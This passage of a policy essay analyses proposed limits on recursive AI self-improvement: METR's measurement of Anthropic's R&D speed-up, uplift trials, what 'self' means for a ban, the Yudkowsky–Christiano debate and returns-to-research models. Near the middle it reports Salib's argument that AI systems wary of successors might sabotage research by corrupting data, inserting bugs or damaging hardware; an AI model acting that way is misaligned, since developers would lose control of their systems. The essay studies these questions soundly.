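Limited computing power may reduce the 2.2-fold speedup further, because experiments prepared faster will wait in a queue if the company has too few chips to run them. But people can adapt, for instance by testing many small ideas instead of planning one large run. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it treats the remaining 40 days as fixed.

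Cotra applies a formula that economists often use and that allows for such substitution. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so progress comes from both. If both contributed equally in the past and training computation keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software contributed twice as much as computation, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

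Faster software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same chips, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. So AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. After several months at the higher speed, the easy improvements are gone, and Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic would now need to be about ten times as productive, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

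By the same formula, the published thresholds are far apart. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, software progress runs 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast (when software and training computation contribute equally). A company crosses Threshold One at roughly this point, because losing the agents would hurt it as much as losing half its staff. Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to double. A rule that used Threshold One's wording would therefore stop companies years of human effort earlier than one that used Anthropic's, though both wordings sound as if they describe research in which AI does most of the work.

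### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up tasks. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. In this study, a limit based on what employees report would have counted a slowdown as a speed-up.

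METR ran the trial again after models improved. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models do speed developers up, but that the method had stopped being reliable. Developers now decline to do some tasks without AI, so the tasks where AI helps most drop out of the comparison, and the true gain is probably larger than the measured one. An update from METR (2026) adds that some developers chose different kinds of task because they had agents, some produced work of different quality with AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

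METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

In a trial where two groups use different models to speed up a script, everyone does the same task and nobody has to work without AI. But the trial measures the gain from one model to the next, not how far either group was ahead of people with no AI. Speeding up a script is also unusually easy to score, and it is the sort of work agents do best.

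Companies mostly rely on surveys, which are cheaper. METR found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that they voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the estimate is close to the tenfold gain the formula calls for. The figure is less startling under Amdahl's law, because working 12 times as fast on 60% of the work makes the whole only 2.2 times as fast.

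### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach ignores tasks and looks at how fast the models improve. METR took this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay it.

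The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The data included models that Anthropic had never released, each dated from when most employees could use it. Without them, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it.

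The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as about the relative difficulty of the benchmark questions, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The ratio is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger than it is.

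Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They based this on all the evidence, including much they could not publish.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks like these have answers a program can check, and that companies now train models on such tasks. Scores can therefore rise quickly without a matching improvement in abilities that research needs, such as recognising that an approach has failed. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on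 the fourth, which gives a model no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a format that recent training has not concentrated on.

The error could also go the other way. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already answer nearly everything correctly and have little room to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their report that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A legal limit would thus depend on measurements that become less reliable as models approach it.

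### How much of the speed is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It calls the 80% a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

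Suppose these central figures are right, so that Anthropic made two years of progress in one. One of the two years is extra, and AI supplied 0.8 of it. Without AI the company would have made 1.2 years of progress, so the acceleration factor is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. For a total speed T (the old rate being 1) and an AI share a of the extra, the general formula is

acceleration factor = T / (1 + (1 − a) × (T − 1))

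| Total speed | AI's share of the extra | Speed without AI | Acceleration factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In October 2026, Anthropic would therefore have reached a limit of 2 on total speed but not a limit of 2 on AI's contribution. With AI's share at 80%, total speed would have to reach about 2.7 before the contribution reached 2. Adding AI's 0.8 to the old rate of 1 gives 1.8, which is still below the limit. Anthropic's July policy avoids this calculation. In Cotra's paraphrase, its test is a doubling of total speed that is "plausibly" due to AI. That is easier to apply, but it doesn't specify whether a share of 50% would be enough.

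The baseline matters just as much. METR compared the past year with the 19 months before it, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a measured ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.6, which is well below Anthropic's threshold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure itself. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but companies also use computation to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. His calculation uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for this research compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour explains 55% of the faster software progress and compute 45%, and any further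 cause brings AI's share below half.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but the company dropped that check midway. Even with better data, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, someone could fairly credit AI with their effect too.

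When causes reinforce each other, their shares of the result can add up to more than 100%. Suppose Anthropic runs at twice its old speed, but would run at 1.2 times that speed without AI and 1.4 times without the extra chips. Removing AI would eliminate 80% of the gain, and removing the chips would eliminate 60%. A company that wanted to stay under a limit on AI's contribution would credit the chips with 60% and AI with the remaining 40%, while a regulator would credit AI with 80%. The law would therefore have to fix the method in advance. The natural choice is to ask how fast the company would go if it lost only the AI help, since a ban would remove that help.

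### Enforcing a limit on speed

The test is easy to criticize for its timing. METR reported on 5 November that models Anthropic already had on 15 July might have crossed its early warning threshold. In those almost four months, a company working at twice its old speed would make nearly eight months of progress. Estimates of the speed-up also change quickly. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, to 1.7 for a later model and then to 1.9. Forecasts were no more reliable, since the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

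Part of the delay is avoidable. Anthropic's threshold already applies to progress the company expects, so it can be met before that progress happens. A drafter could also set a warning level at 1.5 and require monthly estimates above it. METR's fixed task takes each participant only eight hours, so a company could run similar trials on a new model before its researchers start using it. The 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei proposes would leave plenty of time. The results would be a rough guide to the model's effect on one kind of work, but they would come early enough to act on.

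Wide margins of error are harder to fix. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a regulator could not prove that Anthropic exceeded the limit of 2, and Anthropic could not prove that it was below 2. So whoever bears the burden of proof loses, at least for speeds near the limit. Someone who thinks the danger is grave will want the company to bear it, which in effect sets the limit well below 2.

Another problem is that companies hold the data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may well be sincere, since publishing ways to go faster would undermine a slowdown. But METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement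 more than is ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

The public version of the August risk report put the speed-up below 2, which left out detail from the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

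Government inspectors with legal powers could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Inspections would also need few staff, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year per company, and only a few companies are near the frontier. The inspectors would need to be more independent than METR, one of whose team members received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

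A binding limit would also change the companies' incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR was measuring Anthropic's progress while the company prepared to sell shares to the public, when rapid progress is good news. Under a limit, the same company would prefer a measurement that showed slow progress. It could leave a strong model out of the index, keep it from most employees so that its official date came later, or stop preparing its models for the regulator's benchmarks. Inspectors would have to choose the tests themselves and run them on every internal model. METR did not ask to do this and was not allowed to.

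The most serious objection to a limit on total speed is that it also restricts progress unrelated to AI help. A company could break the law without using any agents if it doubled its computing power or its researchers thought of something as useful as training models to reason. The limit could also miss the AI-driven research it was meant to catch. If chips became scarce while agents took over more of the research, the two effects could cancel out and leave total speed unchanged.

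A limit on the total speed of improvement suits people who fear that society can't keep up. Models that improve twice as fast leave half as much time to prepare, whether humans or AI did the research, and the regulator doesn't have to work out how much AI contributed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly restricts both human and automated research. The limit works much less well for people who fear that flaws will pass from model to model, since a company could stay far below it while AI systems built every successor.

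Tadepalli concludes instead that regulation should restrict the computing power used for research. Inspectors can count chips as they are used, months before any index shows a faster trend, and no one has to estimate what the company would have done without AI. With the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, a company that kept its research compute constant would need researchers 3.5 times as productive to double its software progress, rather than twice as productive if compute also doubled. A limit on compute would therefore slow AI-driven research considerably without stopping it. It would also reduce the chips available to human researchers, including those testing whether models are safe.

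## Whether improving a successor is self-improvement

AI systems that do AI research mostly work on other systems, as Claude does at Anthropic. Whether this breaks a ban on self-improvement depends on what "self" covers. A speed limit on AI development doesn't raise this question, because it applies no matter which model helped build which.

### From changing oneself to building the next model

In I. J. Good's 1965 argument, a machine designs other machines. Self-modification appeared in definitions later. Among the definitions Cunningham collected, Yudkowsky's "seed AI" and Stephen Omohundro's "self-improving AI", both from 2007, are systems that change themselves. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an AI that designs "an improved version of itself", which could mean changing itself or building a successor. Anthropic's 2026 definition mentions only a successor.

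Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that the shift away from Yudkowsky's original sense of the term matters. In that sense, an AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on. It might notice, for example, that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it directly. Today's models can't do this because they have no special insight into their own parameters. They can only curate data, tune settings and improve training tasks, much as human researchers do.

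Lermen thinks an AI that could read and edit its own workings would almost certainly improve very fast, but it would also probably understand how its preferences are encoded and could preserve them. AI systems that build successors would improve more slowly, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. On this view, which route is more worrying depends on whether one mainly fears speed or inherited flaws. Lermen expects people to lose control by default in both cases.

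The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes a "hard" form, in which an AI changes its design but keeps all its memories and goals, from an "easy" form, in which one model trains another from scratch. One reader didn't see how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The reply was that the hard form keeps all the information in the old model's weights (its parameters).

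For a language model, editing itself differs little from building a successor. Writing code doesn't change the model that writes it. To alter its own weights, an agent would normally run a program that loads a copy of them, adjusts the copy and saves the result as a new file. The old file remains until someone deletes it. The edited model is therefore a second model, which differs from a successor trained from scratch mainly in its starting weights.

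### What each meaning would permit

The narrowest definition of "self" is a particular set of weights. A ban based on it would only stop a model from editing its own weights, and the model could easily avoid the ban by copying its weights and training the copy. If the copy still counts as the same self, the drafter has to decide how much it can change before it no longer does.

A wider definition covers a model's lineage, which could mean later models that start from its weights or learn from its output. Shared weights matter, since hidden traits in Cloud and colleagues' experiments passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Learning from output is a much looser link. The web pages DeepSeek trained on contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 would partly belong to OpenAI's lineage even though DeepSeek never chose to train on those answers.

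"Self" could also mean the developer, so that no company could use its own models to improve its own models. This definition covers a successor trained from scratch, but two companies could get around the prohibition by swapping models. It would also bar Anthropic from doing research with Claude that any of its customers could still do.

The widest definition of "self" includes the whole organisation of people and machines. Under this definition, a company improves itself whenever it gets better at research, even when the improvement comes from a person's idea. A ban that used it would forbid ordinary human research as well as automated research.

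The table tests these definitions on four examples. The last row shows wording such as "itself or other AI systems", which avoids the question.

| Meaning of "self" | A model edits its own weights | It trains its successor from scratch | It improves a rival company's model | It trains a smaller copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Same lineage | Forbidden | Forbidden if the successor learns from its output | Forbidden if the rival's model learns from its output | Forbidden |
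| Same developer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Whole organisation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the copy helps with research |
| Any AI system | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The lineage definition handles the smaller copy badly, because it forbids ordinary distillation but sometimes allows a stronger successor. Every definition except the last is too permissive about the rival's model, because it allows at least some help that could advance the frontier.

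### Improvement without a self

Treating the whole organisation as the self fits *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a Future of Humanity Institute report that describes recursive improvement spread across many separate systems, which Drexler calls services. The services that build AI are themselves products of this process, so better AI leads to better AI-building services without any single system improving itself.

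Drexler also argued that developers would prefer this arrangement because packing all of these abilities into one self-changing agent makes the engineering harder and adds nothing useful. He thought it better to collect experience from many copies of a system, train an upgrade centrally, test it and then release it. If an upgrade automatically replaces the old version, people may call that self-modification, but only because they find it convenient to treat the upgrading process as part of the system.

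Drexler thought that improvement spread over many services was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. He expected this loop to be controllable but saw no obvious limit to its speed. He thought basic research needs little human intervention because it doesn't act on the world directly.

By 2026, Anthropic was using Claude to write code, review code and judge the results of other Claude models' work, although Drexler had expected general-purpose agents to be products of AI development and not components of it. This weakens the safety benefit he hoped for from separate services checking one another, because a flaw in Claude could affect both the code and the review. A narrow idea of "self" is still useful here, because a rule could require that the model reviewing a change not share weights or lineage with the model that wrote it. A company could comply without giving up automated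 review.

In November 2026, Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and answered that it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Salvaggio builds on a remark by Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. If the system includes only a task that a program can score, the loop may work well. If it also includes choosing the question and recognising failure, the same models may do badly.

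Salvaggio cites a test in which researchers gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and graded their attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed at much of the rest and kept going when an approach was clearly fruitless. Salvaggio thinks many copies of one model also lack the variety that a self-improving system needs, and compares the result to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If that is right, a thousand copies of Claude are a poorer research organisation than one would expect from their number, and the people and other models around them are doing more of the improving than one would estimate by counting agents. This could change as models get better at choosing questions.

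### Yudkowsky and Christiano on Arbital

If an AI that changes itself is more dangerous than one that builds another AI, a drafter has a reason to define "self" carefully. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* on Arbital, a website for explaining ideas about AI safety.

Yudkowsky describes a class of AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. Such a system could get its capabilities from running on a very large computing cluster while people continuously monitored it. He thinks this would make several safety problems much simpler, including limiting dangerous abilities and keeping an AI's goals stable when it can change itself.

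He also sees drawbacks. Developers would give up whatever self-improvement could have added, and nobody knows whether such a system could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. Even developers with good intentions might fail to prevent self-improvement. People can't rewire their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains don't. An AI that can't change itself might likewise build outside tools, and supervisors might miss some of them. This is a further problem for a ban based on weights, since an agent can extend its abilities without changing any parameters.

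Christiano replied that there is no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing AI systems. He argued that researchers already use powerful tools, that the tools will improve, and that eventually human involvement will stop helping. Until then, better tools may increase or reduce people's understanding and control, depending on the tools. He saw no reason why self-modification should change the problem if people can control an AI that doesn't modify itself. In his view, if an AI starts designing others against its developers' wishes, they have already lost control of it.

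Christiano then tried to reconstruct the worry. AI might be very good at designing capable AI and much worse at making it controllable, but that problem would come from uneven abilities and have little to do with the tools being AI. Developers could refuse the tools' help and proceed slowly, but this would be another plan to coordinate on inefficient methods, which he considered "clearly doomed" unless the world came to see the situation as extraordinarily dire. Self-modification would matter separately only if progress were so fast that an offshoot inside a careful project could overpower the project before anyone reacted.

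Yudkowsky agreed that this was the kind of scenario he feared. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat. He expected AI that creates AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. He didn't object to ordinary training, because although a neural network arguably improves itself as it trains, the algorithm doesn't change so much that people stop understanding it. The approach would matter if a well-funded organisation could reach advanced AI with known algorithms and turn down the kinds of AI help that make a system hard to understand, without falling behind smaller rivals.

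Christiano was still unconvinced. He granted that people can test by experiment whether an AI design works, while testing whether it is under control may require asking a person. That could make people relatively better at control work than at design, but it doesn't mean AI would be no help with control. He also granted that a failure in one round of design can carry over into later rounds. His main, narrower claim was that if people can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's doesn't make control much harder.

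By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano were mostly arguing about whether people would still understand and control the result. Yudkowsky's exception for ordinary training suggests that his line depends more on whether people understand the system than on whether the successor counts as the same system. Later evidence counts against "not at all", since Anthropic's agents did well on the problem of supervising stronger models. But people wrote the scoring rules, which fits Christiano's point that control work is hard to score.

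Christiano gave a further reason to treat the two cases alike in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argued that an AI deciding whether another AI should exist should ask how good the result would be, whether the other AI is a new design or a later version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's mathematical paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* takes much the same approach, modeling self-modification as an agent approving the construction of very similar agents with similar goals.

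Christiano adds that previous versions of a system can watch their successors operate, and that saving up changes until they add 30% to productivity slows research by less than 25%, probably much less. In a simple model where the speed of progress is proportional to current productivity, a 30% gain takes ln 1.3, or about 0.26, units of time if every small change takes effect at once. If productivity stays fixed until the whole batch is ready, it takes 0.30 units, about 14% longer. A law could therefore require every change to an AI to be a separate version that people test alongside the old one. Self-modification would then amount to building a successor. Saving up changes would slow research modestly, and testing would take some time too.

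### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that capable AI systems may have their own reason to refuse to improve themselves. The paper starts from the standard case for fearing advanced AI. A stronger system may have different goals from its maker, almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals match its maker's. These concerns also apply when the maker is an AI.

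Salib imagines an AI rewarded in training for making paper clips. It bent a lot of metal and came to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a stronger successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI, it is a powerful competitor for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI values only the metal it bends itself.

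This argument works only if the two systems are distinct, meaning that their goals can differ, but they needn't be separate machines. An AI that retrained itself could also end up with goals it would have rejected before, so Salib sets aside the question of whether it would still be the same AI. In the "hard" form of self-improvement, the AI's goals stay unchanged, so it would not face this risk.

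Salib expects three abilities to emerge in order of difficulty: recognising the danger, improving AI and solving alignment. An AI would see the risk before it could improve itself safely, so progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, an AI could improve itself safely, but Salib thinks people, who can already improve AI, would then probably solve alignment soon too.

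No such plateau had appeared by late 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Salib exempts systems that lack even a basic model of their own goals, and warns that people might use them to improve AI. That exemption may cover some current models, but Salib thought GPT-4 could already explain the danger one AI poses to another. It seems more likely that the ability to state the argument doesn't give a model a motive to act on it.

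A drafter therefore shouldn't rely on AI systems' reluctance to build stronger models as a substitute for a ban. That reluctance would also bring dangers. Salib suggests that reluctant systems might cooperate to stop people from building stronger models by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This might slow AI development, but only because developers had lost control of their existing systems.

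### Rank instead of identity

Willison (2026) quotes a rule that Jeremy Howard proposed in June 2026 for companies that say they want a slowdown. Only the laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to stop using that model for frontier work. The rule therefore depends on rank and does not use the word "self". Howard argued that it would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power.

Under this rule, the leading laboratory could not let its top model edit its own weights or train its successor. A rival could use the same model to improve its own models. Distilling the model into a smaller copy would probably be legal anywhere, since the copy is unlikely to advance the frontier. The rule gives a better result for distillation than most definitions of "self" do.

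The restriction would keep passing from one company to another, because rivals could use the leader's model to overtake it. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some index and company B's scores 97. A must stop using its model for frontier work, but B can use A's model and might reach 103. The restriction then passes to B, and A can use B's model to reach 106. The frontier keeps rising, and the restriction slows it only if the company in second place is worse at research.

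The rule also needs a ranking that companies can't manipulate. Different models lead on different tests, and a laboratory could keep its strongest model secret while an older one holds the top rank. Howard's requirement that everyone else get access would prevent this if it could be enforced, but it would also force companies to release models that they might have reason to withhold because of their hacking abilities. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period raises fewer of these problems, because it depends on how a model compares with its own company's earlier ones and also applies to the company in second place.

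## Gains in AI research ability as the thing to prohibit

Most improvements to an AI system do nothing to produce the next improvement. A model that reads medical scans more accurately helps patients, but it can't write a better training program. A model that gets better at AI research can, and its successor may be better still. A drafter who mainly fears compounding could leave other uses of AI alone and adopt a narrower rule:

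> No one may use an AI system to make an AI system better at AI research.

Whether a project was legal would then depend on what it produced, not on how people and machines shared the work. Zoph and Le's controller would be legal, since it produced only image classifiers. But any of the seven reference cases would be illegal if it led to a model better at research, even if AI had only autocompleted a few lines of the training code.

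Better chips can help to design better chips, so research ability isn't the only thing that compounds. But as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better model to work on its own research almost immediately. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether this faster software loop would speed up or die out.

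### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out a simple model of the loop. Software efficiency, S, is the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do when it runs AI. It doubles when a model needs half as much computation for the same work, or when new abilities raise its output by as much. Cumulative research input, R, is all the research effort so far. Returns to research, r, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of R. If both start at 1, then

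S = R^r

While people do the research, R grows as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, the amount of research done each day is proportional to S, so better software produces research faster.

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. But the automated workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes

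2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 this is exactly 1, and growth is steadily exponential. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and at r = 1.3 it takes 0.85 times as long. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the series are:

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Days needed at r = 0.7 | Days needed at r = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 30 | 30 |
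| 2 | 4 times | 40 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 times | 54 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 times | 73 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 times | 98 | 16 |
| Total | | 296 | 112 |

Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take 4.4 years at r = 0.7 and 162 days at r = 1.3. At r = 1.3, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings within 203 days, which can't happen because r will fall as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's 2026 paper on intelligence explosions adds that if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but the curve would never become vertical.

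Training runs are the most obvious source of such a minimum, since they can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If efficiency rose 30-fold, the company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective computation.

Even r = 0.7 would be alarming in practice, because efficiency would still rise 32-fold in under ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this gain with a year of progress at the present pace, including progress from extra hardware, but it would come when AI could already do all AI research. A rule that took effect only when r exceeded 1 would not restrict this gain.

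### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and get 4, though they put little trust in this figure. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

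*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses more recent data. The efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. The corresponding logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates that Tadepalli collected, including two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

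| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the values Ho and Whitfill found, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill themselves think the evidence rests on weak data and badly specified models.

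Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. This model divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Each has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

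Tadepalli's central estimate for returns on the capability side is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

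A ban on "gains in research ability" suggests a model that can do something new, but a company that halved the cost of running its research agents would double its automated workforce without raising any test score. A ban that ignored such savings would miss the part of the loop that is more likely to hold progress back, while one that covered them would restrict some of the most ordinary engineering in the industry, because every customer wants models that are cheaper to run.

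### Recursive criticality

The rule also assumes that the danger lies in a model's abilities. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead places the boundary in the whole research system, including the people, computers and review procedures around the models. Burtsev defines a recursive reproduction number, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

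R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, integration and training to reach a successor. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles when R_AI is above 1, and its effect fades when R_AI is below 1.

Suppose a is 3, σ is 2, and half of the potential benefit reaches the successor. R_AI is then 3 × 0.5/2, or 0.75. If the company improves its testing and review so that 80% reaches the successor, R_AI rises to 1.2. The company crosses the boundary without any model getting better at research, so a ban based on models' abilities would not apply.

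Faster progress isn't a reliable sign of crossing the boundary either. In the basic version of Burtsev's model, more chips or researchers speed up progress without changing R_AI. A system whose R_AI has only just passed 1 may amplify its gains so slowly that the change looks like ordinary acceleration.

In the model, Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow the amplification but leave R_AI above 1. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the amplification. With R_AI at 1.5 and two cycles a year, a small lead grows at most 2.25-fold (1.5²) in a year. A wait that lengthened each cycle from 0.5 to 0.7 years would reduce this to about 1.8-fold.

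Another difficulty is that companies learn from one another. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from each of the other two. The group's number is then 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, but an inspector who looked only at each company's own loop would find all three safely below 1.

Nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ for a real company, so Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations. In one of them, R_AI never reaches 1, but AI's help still shortens the time to superintelligence from about 96 years to 74. That scenario is a useful warning against treating 1 as a safety limit.

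### Measuring research ability

A ban on gains in research ability needs a test that detects them. Three well-known benchmarks appeared in 2024 and 2025. MLE-bench, from OpenAI, tests agents on 75 past machine learning contests from the website Kaggle, and the best agent at its launch earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. PaperBench, also from OpenAI, has agents reproduce 20 published research papers from scratch, and the best agent at its launch scored 21%. RE-Bench, from METR, compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended engineering problems. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when both had much more time.

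Those scores are now far out of date. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Newer tests are longer or closer to real work. PostTrainBench (2026) tests whether agents can post-train a model by themselves. OpenAI tests its models on debugging problems from its own research, and GPT-6 still fails some that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

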